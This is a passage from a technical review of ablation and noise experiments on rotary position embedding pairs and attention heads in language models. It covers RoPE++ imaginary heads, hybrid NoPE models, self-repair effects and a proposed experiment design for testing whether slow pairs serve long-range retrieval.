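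A second experiment used 12-layer models trained on generated mathematics problems with two, five or ten operations. Problems with more operations spread related information over longer distances, and the models trained on them used slower pairs across their layers. Since all the models had the same position embedding, the embedding alone can't determine what each pair is for.

However, these results only measure amplitude, which can be large without improving the answer. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie didn't freeze or zero pairs in these models to see which ones the tasks required. The theory also doesn't explain heavy use of the very slowest pairs. For a width of 8,192 tokens at base 500,000, it favours roughly pair 38, while pairs 56 to 63 turn less than 5 degrees over that distance.

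Slowing every pair of dimensions, instead of stopping some of them, gives more direct evidence that rotation can determine where a head attends. Another small model was trained on sequences containing eight pairs of items, where the answer always matched the fifth pair. Given 16 pairs of items, it still attended to the same offset. Halving all the rotation speeds moved its attention towards the middle of the longer sequence. The learned queries and keys hadn't changed, so the rotation must have caused the shift.

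A related test on Llama-2-7B shows why freezing studies shouldn't rely on perplexity alone. Slowing the rotation let the model do some arithmetic in texts longer than its usual limit, but lowered accuracy at all lengths. Overall perplexity could be lower than in the unmodified model even when few answers were exactly right. At 16,000 tokens, perplexity on the answers was about 16, worse than the 10 expected from guessing uniformly among ten digits.

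### Where slow still means long-range

When a head must find something by content at an unknown distance, damaging its slowly rotating pairs should harm retrieval. In this important case, the results agree with the view that slow pairs serve long-range attention. Moderately slow pairs can also encode approximate distance over thousands of tokens.

The content explanation accounts better for results on short tasks. A slow pair that matches content 4,000 tokens away also matches it 40 tokens away, which helps explain why zeroing slow dimensions ruined Llama's performance on short mathematics problems. The idea that "fast means local" also needs correcting. Fast pairs are suited to finding a token by its exact position, while finding a nearby token by its content may depend on slow pairs. Finding even a distant token may require a fairly fast pair if its approximate position is known, as in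 the small transformer that Wang and colleagues trained.

Zeroing the 16 slowest dimensions in OLMo lowered recall from 1.00 to 0.885, which Bayram took as evidence that they encode long-range position. Another explanation is that the model needs their content. A simple way to test between the two is to freeze the dimensions' rotation instead of zeroing them, which would turn none of them more than 2.4 degrees from its normal angle. If recall stayed at 1.00, the model would need the dimensions' content and not the position they encode. If recall fell to about 0.885, that would be strong evidence against the content explanation.

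## Adding noise to whole groups of heads in models trained from scratch

Researchers can also add noise to whole heads and compare one kind of head with another. The group behind the noise test on Llama models has done this twice, using small models trained from scratch with equal numbers of two kinds of head. *Beyond Real* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that noise did more harm in one kind and concluded that this kind plays the dominant role in long-context tasks. In *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026), the group was surprised to find that noise did more harm in the heads that seemed less suited to long-range retrieval. They then measured where the heads attend, and the results cast doubt on the inference in the earlier paper.

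### A second score from the same query and key

RoPE's rotation is equivalent to multiplying complex numbers, where each pair of coordinates gives the real and imaginary parts of one number. The attention score uses only the real part of the result. Liu, Song and colleagues proposed RoPE++, which also uses the negative of the imaginary part as the score of an extra head.

We can derive this extra score without complex numbers by giving the query a quarter turn. With (a, b) for the query's coordinates in one pair and (c, e) for the key's, the pair normally adds

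(ac + be) cos(θ_p Δ) + (ae − bc) sin(θ_p Δ)

to the dot product. A clockwise quarter turn changes the query to (b, −a). Putting those values into the same expression gives

(ac + be) sin(θ_p Δ) − (ae − bc) cos(θ_p Δ).

If φ is the angle between the arrows before rotation, the ordinary contribution is |q| |k| cos(θ_p Δ + φ) and the new one is |q| |k| sin(θ_p Δ + φ). The sum of the new contributions over all pairs is the "imaginary" score. A RoPE++ model computes this score in imaginary heads, which run alongside the ordinary, or real, heads. Both kinds of head use the same query weights and keys, so the model can have twice as many heads without storing more keys and values, or the same number of heads while storing half as many.

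To see how the two scores depend on distance, suppose that all arrows have length 1 and that each query arrow points the same way as the key arrow before rotation. The average contribution per pair is then

real: (2/d) Σ cos(θ_p Δ)

imaginary: (2/d) Σ sin(θ_p Δ).

Replacing the sums with integrals gives smooth curves, which have these values at base 10,000:

| Distance in tokens | Real | Imaginary |
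|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 4,000 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

The real curve falls steadily. The imaginary one starts at zero, peaks at about three tokens and then declines very slowly, overtaking the real curve at about 1,300 tokens. Liu, Song and colleagues therefore expected imaginary heads to give more weight to distant tokens. They also based this expectation partly on their group's earlier Llama noise test, which they cited as evidence that dimensions with global attention matter more for long texts.

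However, the curves depend on the arrows starting out aligned, and training can produce any angle between them. If each key arrow started a quarter turn clockwise from its query arrow, the imaginary head would have the falling curve and favour nearby tokens. We therefore can't tell from the design alone which heads will attend to distant text in a trained model.

Liu, Song and colleagues found that imaginary heads in their trained models attended more strongly to the first positions in the text, which they took as a sign of global focus. This is weak evidence because the first tokens are often attention sinks, and a head that attends to a sink isn't necessarily using distant content.

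### Noise in the real and imaginary heads

Liu, Song and colleagues tested models with 376 million and 776 million parameters. They added Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ to either the real or the imaginary part and measured the average RULER score at 4,000 tokens.

Below σ = 0.2, the scores stayed close to the baseline whichever part received the noise. At σ = 1.5, they dropped sharply in both cases. Between these levels, noise in the imaginary part always lowered the scores more. At σ = 1.0, it lowered the smaller model's score by 5 points more than noise in the real part did, and the larger model's by 8 points more. The paper concludes that imaginary attention is dominant in long-context modelling.

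Testing a range of noise levels clearly improved on the Llama experiment, which reported only one result for each set of dimensions. At σ = 0.2 alone, the two parts would have looked equally unimportant, and at σ = 1.5 alone, both would have looked essential.

The gaps are large relative to what such small models can score. After further training on longer texts, RoPE++ models of these sizes with doubled heads scored 36.1 and 42.7 on RULER at 4,000 tokens. But a modest difference in sensitivity could produce a gap of this size. If the larger model's score fell evenly from 42 to nearly zero as σ rose from 0.2 to 1.5, each increase of 0.1 would lower it by about 3.2 points. Noise of 1.0 in the imaginary heads would then do as much damage as noise of about 1.25 in the real heads, and "dominant" is a strong word for a difference of that size.

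### Why the imaginary heads might be more fragile

Equal noise doesn't always disturb different kinds of head equally, but this experiment may have come closer to that than most. Rotating a query by a quarter turn doesn't change its length, and the two kinds of head use the same keys. If the noise was added to the queries or the keys, equal noise would therefore have caused score errors of the same typical size in both kinds of head.

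Errors of the same size can do different amounts of damage because their effect depends on how large they are relative to the gaps between tokens' scores. On the curves above, the real score varies from 0.97 to 0.04 between 1 and 4,000 tokens, while the imaginary score stays between 0.10 and about 0.20, so the same error is much larger relative to the imaginary head's differences. The curves are only averages, so a fair comparison would use the gaps between the needle's score and other tokens' scores in the trained models. If the noise were added to the heads' outputs instead, its relative size would depend on how large those outputs are.

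The shared query weights are another problem, because training can't adjust a query for the imaginary head without also changing what the real head does. Liu, Song and colleagues point out that imaginary attention cannot exist independently, because a head with only the imaginary score would be an ordinary RoPE head whose query weights included the quarter turn.

The two scores also complement each other, because in any one pair the cosine is largest in size where the sine is zero, and vice versa. Later layers could combine the outputs of both heads to judge distances that neither head shows clearly alone. Noise in either part would then spoil the combination, and we couldn't tell from a difference in fragility which part holds the long-range information.

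The test also lacked a task that depends on nearby text. The instructions that Liu, Song and colleagues published with their code mention only RULER at 4,000 tokens for this experiment. They had already run the undamaged models on nine short-text benchmarks, so they could easily have repeated the noise test there. If adding noise to the imaginary heads had also hurt those scores more, the result would show that the model depends more on those heads in general. We could conclude that the two kinds of head specialise only if noise in the real heads did more harm on short texts.

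Scores without noise give some separate but mixed evidence about the value of imaginary heads. The table shows average RULER scores over lengths from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, after further training on long texts.

| Model size | Ordinary RoPE | RoPE++, twice as many heads | RoPE++, same number of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 376M | 18.8 | 25.0 | 18.2 |
| 776M | 27.4 | 29.4 | 28.6 |
| 1.5B | 35.1 | 37.5 | 31.0 |

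Doubling the heads helped at every size, but it also adds computation, which could improve results regardless of what the new heads do. With the number of heads held constant, RoPE++ did slightly better in one case and worse in two, although it used half as many parameters for queries, keys and values. On BABILong, the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model beat the version with doubled heads at every length from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. These results don't show that imaginary heads give a consistent advantage on long texts, though they may well help with some retrieval tasks.

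### Hybrid models and the expected division of labour

Hybrid models combine several kinds of attention, partly to save memory and computation. Full attention, the ordinary kind, covers all earlier tokens. A sliding-window head covers only the most recent tokens (128 in this study). A linear-attention head keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of storing every key.

Liu, He and Qiu used two linear-attention designs, gated linear attention (GLA) and Gated DeltaNet (GDN). In both, a learned gate controls how quickly older information fades. If a gate kept 99 per cent of the summary at each step, 37 per cent of a token's contribution would remain after 100 tokens and almost nothing after 1,000. Liu, He and Qiu therefore group these heads with RoPE and sliding-window heads as "position-biased". NoPE heads use full attention and have no such built-in dependence on distance.

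Previous work suggested that NoPE heads would do the long-range retrieval. Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues (2025), in *Rope to Nope and Back Again*, proposed a hybrid of RoPE and NoPE layers. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) describes work that found that the two kinds of layer play different roles in such hybrids, and that improved performance on longer texts by restricting only the RoPE layers to local windows. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, cite Qiao and colleagues' argument that global attention layers do most of the long-range retrieval in hybrids.

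Experiments that removed parts of other hybrid models supported the same conclusion. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) studied three models that combine attention with recurrent layers, which carry information forward in a running summary. Retrieval accuracy fell to zero when they removed attention, but stayed almost perfect when they kept only 15 per cent of the attention heads.

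*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in a model with 20 attention heads and 492 recurrent heads. When the researchers removed one head at a time, they found that 11 attention heads and only 5 recurrent heads were critical for retrieval. The comparison favored the attention heads, because the researchers had kept the 20 that mattered most for retrieval in the original Llama model.

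### The unexpected noise result

Liu, He and Qiu trained models in which every layer mixed NoPE heads with one kind of position-biased head (RoPE, sliding-window, GLA or GDN), so differences between early and late layers couldn't explain the result. For the noise test, they took models with equal numbers of the two kinds, added Gaussian noise of increasing variance to one kind at a time, and ran RULER and BABILong at 4,000 tokens.

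Adding noise to the position-biased heads did more harm than adding it to the NoPE heads in all four combinations. By the RoPE++ paper's reasoning, this would mean that position-biased heads play the dominant role in long-context tasks.

The sliding-window version shows why that reasoning fails. A sliding-window head can't read anything more than 127 tokens back. Information can travel further by moving through several layers, but even using every layer, it can cover only about 1,000 tokens in the smaller model, which has eight layers, and 1,500 in the larger one, which has 12. If a needle lies further back in a 4,000-token text, its content can reach the answer only with the help of a NoPE head. Yet noise in the sliding-window heads did more harm than noise in the NoPE heads.

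This is consistent with the removal experiments. Removing a component shows whether anything else can replace it, while a noise test compares how well two groups work when their calculations become less precise. Removing heads one at a time also can't show how much harm disturbing hundreds at once would do. A few attention heads could find the needle while the model as a whole was more sensitive to noise elsewhere.

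### Checking where the heads attend

To find out what the NoPE heads were doing, Liu, He and Qiu made three measurements on undamaged models with RoPE and NoPE heads.

The hit rate measures how often a head attends to the needle in a RULER needle task of 4,000 tokens. A hit means that the needle's position is among the k highest attention scores for the tokens at the end of the prompt. NoPE heads had the higher hit rate, and the gap between the two kinds of head was widest at k = 64. A head that ranked 4,096 positions at random would include the needle in its top 64 only 1.6 per cent of the time. But a hit at k = 64 doesn't require the head to give the needle much weight, since up to 63 other tokens may score higher.

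The share of retrieval heads measures how many heads need distant text at all. The definition comes from DuoAttention, which trains a gate for each head. A retrieval head needs access to distant tokens, while a streaming head can work mainly from the first few tokens and the most recent ones. More of the NoPE heads had high retrieval scores. However, Liu, He and Qiu counted any score above 0.001 as high on a scale from 0 to 1, and most scores were close to zero. A high score may therefore reflect only slight use of distant text. The label also covers heads that read distant text for any purpose, not only copying.

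Attention entropy shows how widely a head spreads its weights. For N tokens with weights w_j, the normalised version is

−Σ w_j log w_j / log N.

Normalized entropy is 0 if one token receives all the weight and 1 if every token receives the same weight. A head that divided its attention equally among 64 of 4,096 tokens would score 0.5. NoPE heads had higher entropy on average, so they attended more broadly. This was measured on ordinary books instead of needle tasks, so it describes how a head usually attends, which may differ from how it attends when it finds a needle.

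On these measures, the heads that were less fragile in the noise test were more likely to find the needle. The ranking was the same in models with alternating RoPE and NoPE layers, whichever kind came first.

Liu, He and Qiu also extended the hit rate and entropy to linear attention, which has no softmax weights. They instead measured how strongly a head's output responds to a small change in each earlier value. For ordinary attention, this measure equals the attention weight. GLA and GDN heads behaved much like RoPE heads but attended more broadly. Sliding-window heads rarely hit the needle.

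### Coarse search and noise reduction

Liu, He and Qiu propose that NoPE heads locate information coarsely, while position-biased heads reduce the noise from this broad search. Among the NoPE heads, those with higher entropy tended to have lower hit rates, so some of them attended to a lot of text but missed the needle.

Varying the proportion of RoPE to NoPE heads produced results that support this account. In most cases, three RoPE heads for every NoPE head worked best, and adding more NoPE heads weakened performance on texts longer than those used in training. As the share of NoPE heads grew, some of them had high hit rates, but others spread their attention widely and missed the needle. A model may therefore need only a minority of NoPE heads to search the text.

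Enouen and Galhotra provide independent evidence that the search is coarse. They compared three models with 665 million parameters, trained on texts of 16,000 tokens. One used full attention with RoPE in every layer. The other two alternated sliding-window and full-attention layers, and one of these had no position embedding in its full-attention layers. In the first two tasks below, the model had to find one of four keys, each four words long.

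| Task | RoPE, full attention | RoPE, alternating layers | Alternating layers, NoPE in full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key among four, no words in common | 97.0 | 92.6 | 88.2 |
| One key among four, two words in common | 84.6 | 75.4 | 57.4 |
| Return all requested values (RULER multi-value) | 35.0 | 44.0 | 80.8 |

The model with NoPE layers was much better at collecting several relevant items but worse at rejecting similar ones. We'd expect both results from a broad search by content. Most of the change on the last two tasks came from removing the rotation, since the other alternating model was much closer to the ordinary one.

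The evidence that position-biased heads reduce noise is less direct. It comes from their narrower attention and from the poor results of models with too many NoPE heads, but Liu, He and Qiu didn't measure the noise reduction itself.

Another possibility is that the position-biased heads prepare the text for the search. Suppose the text states that the code for Paris is 4071. A NoPE head can look for "Paris", but the model has to copy "4071", which comes a few tokens later. An earlier head that can use position could record beside "4071" that "Paris" came shortly before it. Noise in the position-biased heads would then erase the records that the NoPE heads search for.

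A useful next experiment would measure the NoPE heads' hit rate while adding noise to the other, position-biased heads. If the hit rate fell, the position-biased heads would be helping with the search. If it held steady but the answers became wrong, the noise would be damaging a later step, such as separating the needle from its surroundings or writing the answer. Testing the model on short texts would also show whether the noise had simply damaged its general language ability.

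The broader attention of NoPE heads might explain some of their resistance to noise. If the noise is added to the values, the error in a head's output has variance σ² Σ w_j² in each dimension. For a head that attends equally to 64 tokens, the standard deviation is an eighth of what it is for a head that attends to one. The same noise would therefore disturb the outputs of NoPE heads less, whatever their role. Noise in the keys or outputs wouldn't average out this way, so it matters where the noise is added. The comparison is harder still for GLA and GDN, because they have no softmax.

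The roles may also depend on which types of heads a model combines. When Liu, He and Qiu paired RoPE heads with sliding-window or linear-attention heads, the sliding-window or linear-attention heads took over the narrow attention, and the overall pattern resembled that in models with NoPE heads. They also tried to study NoPE heads on their own, but training a model with only NoPE heads was unstable. They therefore treat broad attention as a property of NoPE heads in hybrid models, not of NoPE in general.

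### What this means for the RoPE++ result

A group of heads can be more fragile because it finds the information, prepares or cleans up the text for other heads, or is disturbed more by the same noise. The hybrid study shows that the group most likely to find the needle can be less fragile, so the RoPE++ test can't establish that imaginary heads do most of the long-range processing.

A more direct test would compare hit rates, or how often real and imaginary heads attend to distant needles. If imaginary heads did so more often, the original conclusion would be much more plausible. Measuring attention to the needle instead of to the first tokens would also avoid confusing retrieval with attention sinks.

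The distinction matters in practice because many recent open models mix attention types. Liu, He and Qiu list Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-K3, which combine full or sparse attention with linear attention, and Gemma 4, which combines full and sliding-window attention. Some researchers are also starting to choose the mixture head by head, as in *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which bases its design on an analysis of what individual heads do. A designer who relied on the noise test alone might keep the fragile position-biased heads and cut the NoPE heads, which could leave a sliding-window hybrid unable to read a distant needle.

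## What a drop in accuracy can and cannot show

The main experiments on long-range attention differed in what was damaged, which tasks were run and which controls were used. Most still led to the same kind of conclusion, that one set of dimensions or heads has a certain role.

| Study | Damage | Tasks or measures | Control | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Zeroing whole heads in which slower pairs take over with distance | Questions on short and long texts, passkey | Equal share of random heads | These heads model long distances |
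| Liu and colleagues, Llama models | Noise in dimensions 0–69 or 70–127 | Needle test | The other set | Upper dimensions hold long-range information, lower ones local context |
| Chiang and Yogatama | Zeroing the fastest or slowest dimensions of retrieval heads | Questions with the answer near or far, short mathematics | Equal number from the other end | Slow dimensions are crucial for distant text, and for short mathematics too |
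| Jin and colleagues | Replacing the largest query and key entries in all heads | Tasks based on the prompt, stored facts | Smallest entries | Large values serve the reading of the prompt |
| Liu, Song and colleagues | Noise in real or imaginary heads | RULER | The other kind of head | Imaginary heads dominate long-context work |
| *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* | Stopping the rotation of fast, medium or slow pairs | Attention at a fixed offset, no task | Equal numbers from the other bands | Fast pairs create the pattern |
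| Oka and colleagues | Stopping the rotation of slow pairs in all heads | Perplexity | Several shares of pairs | Models make little use of the slowest pairs |
| Bayram | Zeroing the slowest dimensions of retrieval heads | Needle halfway through the text, perplexity | Fast, random and large-weight dimensions; other heads | Slow dimensions serve long-range retrieval |
| Wu, Du and Peng | Freezing or deleting fast pairs in 5 per cent of heads | Retrieval and position tasks | Freezing against deleting | Fast pairs help or harm depending on the task |
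| Liu, He and Qiu | Noise in NoPE or position-biased heads | RULER, BABILong, attention on the needle | The other kind of head | NoPE heads search broadly, the others reduce noise |

In the last of these studies, the noise test and the attention measurements pointed to different heads, which is a reason to doubt conclusions based on accuracy alone.

### The missing half of the double dissociation

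For fast and slow pairs, the results fill the four cells of a double dissociation unevenly.

| Damaged pairs | Task that needs distant text | Task that needs nearby text |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Accuracy falls in every model tested, if the damage covers enough heads | Mixed: Llama still answers from the nearest document but fails at short mathematics |
| Fast | Little change on average when the damage is confined to retrieval heads | Hardly tested |

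No published experiment appears to show that losing the fast pairs harms local tasks while sparing distant retrieval. Chiang and Yogatama came closest when they zeroed Qwen's fast dimensions, but their mask left most previous-token heads intact. Wu, Du and Peng's position task had too few questions to show this. Urrutia and colleagues found a crossed pattern in one-head transformers, but it separates position from content rather than near from far.

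There is also reason to think that a clean version of the pattern may not exist. In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li (2026) damaged the positional signal in one head at a time by deleting the sine part of the rotary pairs' contributions to the dot product and leaving the cosine part. Without the sine part, a head would give the same score to tokens one place back and one place ahead, so its preference for the previous token flattens. The task was induction, in which a model reads a random sequence twice and must use the first copy to predict the second.

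In all three models tested, the head that did the most harm when damaged was one that Li had already ranked first or second for attending to the previous token. Damaging it raised the loss on induction from 0.52 to 2.24 in Pythia-410m, from 0.56 to 1.11 in Pythia-1.4B and from 0.30 to 0.91 in Llama-3-8B. For 92 to 99 per cent of heads, the loss changed by less than 0.01. Li removed the sine part from pairs of every speed, but previous-token heads in Llama-3-8B tend to carry the sine part in their fast pairs.

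Induction requires the model to copy from earlier in the text, possibly from far back. If damaging a previous-token head ruins induction, then damaging the fast pairs in every head could well ruin distant retrieval too. The needle test probably has the same problem, because a five-character passphrase usually spans several tokens, and after producing one of them the model has to find what came next in the original. The lower-left cell may be marked "little change" only because nobody has damaged the fast pairs in the right heads.

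### Parts that support the work

A previous-token head records beside each token which token came before it, but doesn't find or copy the answer itself. A later head, called an induction head, searches those records. Li checked this connection by measuring how well each earlier head's output matches what an induction head's queries and keys respond to. In GPT-2 small, the known previous-token head ranked first among 60 to 72 earlier heads for each of three induction heads. In Pythia-410m, the known previous-token head ranked first among 128 to 176 earlier heads.

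An experimenter who saw only the drop in accuracy might mistake the previous-token head for a retrieval head. They could make the same mistake with slow pairs, if those pairs maintain attention sinks, and with the position-biased heads in hybrid models.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the lesion method on a machine that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Roughly 1,560 transistors were necessary for all three games, and about as many were necessary for none. A few hundred were necessary for only one or two.

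Transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and a game fails if its program depends on an operation that has been disabled. If disabling one transistor stops only *Donkey Kong* and disabling another stops only *Space Invaders*, the results form a double dissociation. But neither transistor has a function that concerns a game, so it would be wrong to call the first a *Donkey Kong* transistor. Even four filled cells would therefore establish only that two tasks depend on partly different components, not what those components compute.

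Rotary pairs are easier to study by damaging them than transistors are, because we know how fast each pair rotates. A theory about a pair's role can predict the distances at which damage should begin to matter. The needle test is also much closer to a single operation than a video game is. Someone who only wants to prune a model may not need to know the mechanism, because a set of dimensions has to stay if removing it ruins the tasks that matter.

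### When other components compensate

Later components can hide damage to attention layers as well as to the neurons that Ahmad and colleagues studied. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled attention layers in a language model that was recalling facts, and found that another attention layer then contributed more to the answer. They also found that late blocks of neurons normally reduce the probability of the model's top candidate for the next token. Both effects appeared even in a model trained without dropout, a method that disables random units during training and might be expected to make a network robust to damage.

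Suppose a head normally adds 2.0 to the answer's logit, the number from which the model computes the answer's probability. A researcher disables the head, and later components add 1.5 more than usual. The head's direct effect is 2.0, but the total effect of disabling it is a drop of only 0.5, and the answer may still have the highest logit. Accuracy reflects the total effect, so the head looks unimportant.

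Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), studied how later components compensate for damage to earlier ones, using ordinary text and models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. Sometimes the later components overcompensated, and the answer ended up with more support than before the damage.

More recent work suggests that something similar happens all the time. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers write in undamaged models from seven families. In five of them, including Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral and Qwen2, each layer tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, which means that if the two contributions are equally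 long, the second layer cancels about a fifth of the first.

Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of one layer's contribution and found that the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. Damaging a layer therefore changes both what it writes and how much of that the next layer removes. Corrections per token rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of context, so comparing short and long texts may also mean comparing different amounts of correction. GPT-2 and Phi models did not show the pattern, which is one reason to be careful about applying GPT-2 results to newer models.

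Compensation mainly weakens null results. It gives little reason to doubt a large drop, because the drop is what remains after the rest of the model has compensated. However, it can distort a comparison between two sets. Slow pairs might look more important than fast ones because the model has fewer substitutes for them. In Li's experiment, damaging other strong previous-token heads one at a time had almost no effect, as we'd expect if several heads do the same job. Damaging a whole group at once, as Bayram did, allows less compensation but doesn't rule it out.

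### Damage the model has never met

A damaged head can also pass on signals that never occurred in training, and the choice of replacement value affects how much this happens. To check whether this caused a drop in accuracy, researchers usually run a control that should produce equally abnormal signals. When Bayram zeroed 32 slow dimensions in OLMo's retrieval heads, recall collapsed. Zeroing 32 random dimensions also produces abnormal vectors but barely changed recall, so abnormality in general doesn't explain the collapse. This reasoning assumes that both kinds of damage are equally abnormal, which zeroing the same number of dimensions doesn't guarantee.

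Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, took more trouble to match their perturbations. They worked on hidden states, the vectors that carry information about each token from layer to layer. One perturbation changed a vector's length without turning it, and the other turned it without changing its length. To move a vector h by a distance δ, they multiplied its length by 1 ± δ/‖h‖ or turned it through an angle of

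arccos(1 − δ² / (2‖h‖²)).

With δ = 5, a vector of length 20 changes length by 25 per cent or turns by about 14 degrees. The tests perturbed layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M and measured next-token loss on encyclopedia text and accuracy at choosing grammatical sentences ("the dogs run" over "the dogs runs").

| Perturbation, δ = 5 | Rise in loss | Fall in grammatical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the vector | 3.76 | 1.6 points |
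| Changing its length | 0.70 | 20.4 points |

Each perturbation does more harm on a different measure. This is the crossed pattern that the rotary experiments lack, but it is still hard to interpret. Turning the vectors raised loss by 3.76, which multiplies perplexity by about 43, so the model predicted text very badly. It still chose the right sentence in 88 per cent of pairs. The two sentences in a pair are nearly identical, and damage that lowers the probability of both by the same amount does not affect the choice.

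Vardhan and Teja proposed that changing a vector's direction does harm by disrupting attention. In Pythia-410M, changing the direction raised attention entropy about five times as much as changing the length did, but in Pythia-1.4B it lowered entropy slightly. One piece of evidence for the mechanism therefore did not replicate in the larger model. The behavioural finding, a difference in loss, did replicate, and at δ = 5 it was even bigger.

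Vardhan and Teja had a better test, in which they saved the outputs of the attention layers from an undamaged run and put them into the damaged one. This recovered 28.4 per cent of the loss caused by turning and 15.2 per cent of the loss caused by changing length in the smaller model, and 23.8 and 2.0 per cent in the larger one. In OPT-1.3B, a model from another family, the order reversed, with 27.0 per cent recovered for turning and 34.4 per cent for changing length. In TinyLlama, even the result for loss reversed, and small changes of length did about five times as much harm as turning. TinyLlama uses a different kind of normalisation, which they suspect is the cause.

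The perturbations also started at the same size but didn't stay matched. Turning the hidden state and changing its length each moved it by 5 units at first, but by the last layer turning had moved it by 124 units on average and changing its length had moved it by 39. Part of the difference in loss may come from this growth, which is another reason to match rotary perturbations by their effect on the attention scores. Vardhan and Teja acknowledge that restoring clean outputs has its own problem, because combining a clean signal with damaged ones may create another state that the model never normally reaches.

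### Dormant pathways

An intervention can even make the model use a pathway it doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) criticises a method that can do this. The method takes an activation from one prompt, replaces its component along a chosen direction with the component from another prompt, and checks whether the answer changes accordingly.

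Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is −1 when the answer is Paris and +1 when it is Rome, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, although a later layer would push the answer towards Rome if it were positive. The model gets its answer from elsewhere in the network. Now suppose we patch values from a Rome prompt's activation, (1, 0), into a Paris prompt's activation, (−1, 0).

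| Swapped component | Result | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First number | (1, 0) | None, because nothing reads it |
| Second number | (−1, 0) | None, because it is 0 in both prompts |
| Diagonal direction, (1, 1) | (0, 1) | Pushed towards Rome |

The diagonal swap turns a difference in the unused number into a change in the dormant number. A researcher searching for the most effective direction would find the diagonal and might conclude that the model stores the answer there.

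Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, showing that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The example still shows that a successful swap isn't enough to establish what a model normally does, and both sides can accept that.

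Zeroing rotary pairs is less vulnerable to this problem than searching for a direction, because RoPE determines the pairs in advance and the researcher can't pick a misleading mixture by optimising for an effect. Adding noise is more vulnerable than zeroing, because noise on the keys can make a head respond to dimensions it doesn't normally use to choose between tokens. Those dimensions then act as a very simple dormant pathway. A noise result that suggests a set of dimensions is important is therefore more convincing if zeroing the same set also lowers accuracy.

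### Several mechanisms for one behaviour

Even after a perfect set of perturbations, several explanations may still fit the results. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation of how the networks compute simple logical functions. They found that different parts of the same network could each reproduce its behaviour, a single part could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the network's internal activity.

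One view is that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts what the model will do and lets us control it. This is reasonable for compression, where a method either preserves performance or doesn't. It is less satisfying for a claim such as "slow pairs encode long-range position", which is meant to rule out the possibility that those pairs match content. To test that claim, we need a measurement for which the competing explanations predict different results.

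A drop in accuracy shows that a trained model relies on a mechanism, but another model, or the same one trained differently, could do the task without it. Deleting the sine part of the rotary pairs from a single head of a finished model multiplied the loss by two to four. When Li instead trained two-layer transformers on an induction task while penalising the sine part until almost none was left, they became just as capable, though they took about 1.4 times as long to learn. Their previous-token head used the cosine part alone, and its attention still peaked one token back.

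### A stronger test

A small laboratory could run a better experiment. OLMo-2-7B would be convenient because its query heads don't share keys and Bayram's results give a rough idea of the doses to use. The aim would be to decide between three accounts of the slow pairs: they serve distant text, they match content at any distance, or damaging them harms the model in general.

Each prompt is a 4,000-token passage from a book with eight inserted sentences, such as "Marta's word is lantern". One of these sentences is about 50 tokens from the end, another is about 3,500 tokens from the end, and the rest are in between. The question asks for one person's word, so changing the name in the question changes the distance to the answer. The near and distant versions differ only in that name, so they have the same length and the same distractors. The order of the names should vary between prompts.

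Each word should be a single token so that the model doesn't have to copy a sequence. The errors are also informative, because a model that can no longer match names to words should often answer with one of the other seven, while a model with more general damage might write something unrelated.

In a third task, the model repeats the last six words before the question in order, which depends on nearby positions. The intact model should do well on all three tasks, but not perfectly. If it gets a perfect score on a task, the researcher can measure the log probability of the right answer instead of accuracy.

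Asking about all eight names also gives a curve of accuracy against distance, which can show patterns that an average over positions would hide. When Urrutia and colleagues gave their small models only slow pairs for a positional task, accuracy tended to form a U across positions. With only fast pairs for a content task, it formed an upside-down U.

The fast set is pairs 0 to 15, which all complete a turn within about 140 tokens. The slow set is pairs 48 to 63, which turn by about 12 degrees or less over the whole prompt. In rotate-half storage, the fast set is at indices 0 to 15 and 64 to 79, and the slow set is at indices 48 to 63 and 112 to 127. To remove a fraction g of a set's contribution to every score, the researcher multiplies the set's query values by 1 − g instead of zeroing them. The dose is the standard deviation of the resulting score changes across tokens.

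Suppose the standard deviation across tokens is 2.0 for the full contribution of the slow pairs and 0.8 for that of the fast pairs. Equal doses then require very different fractions.

| Dose | Slow pairs: fraction removed | Fast pairs: fraction removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 100% |

Zeroing both sets would perturb the slow pairs two and a half times as much as the fast pairs. The researcher should run the test once in the retrieval heads and once in all heads, because the fast pairs may have most of their effect outside the retrieval heads.

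Equal doses can still have different effects on the target. For small changes, the logarithm of the target's attention weight changes by

δ_t − Σ w_j δ_j,

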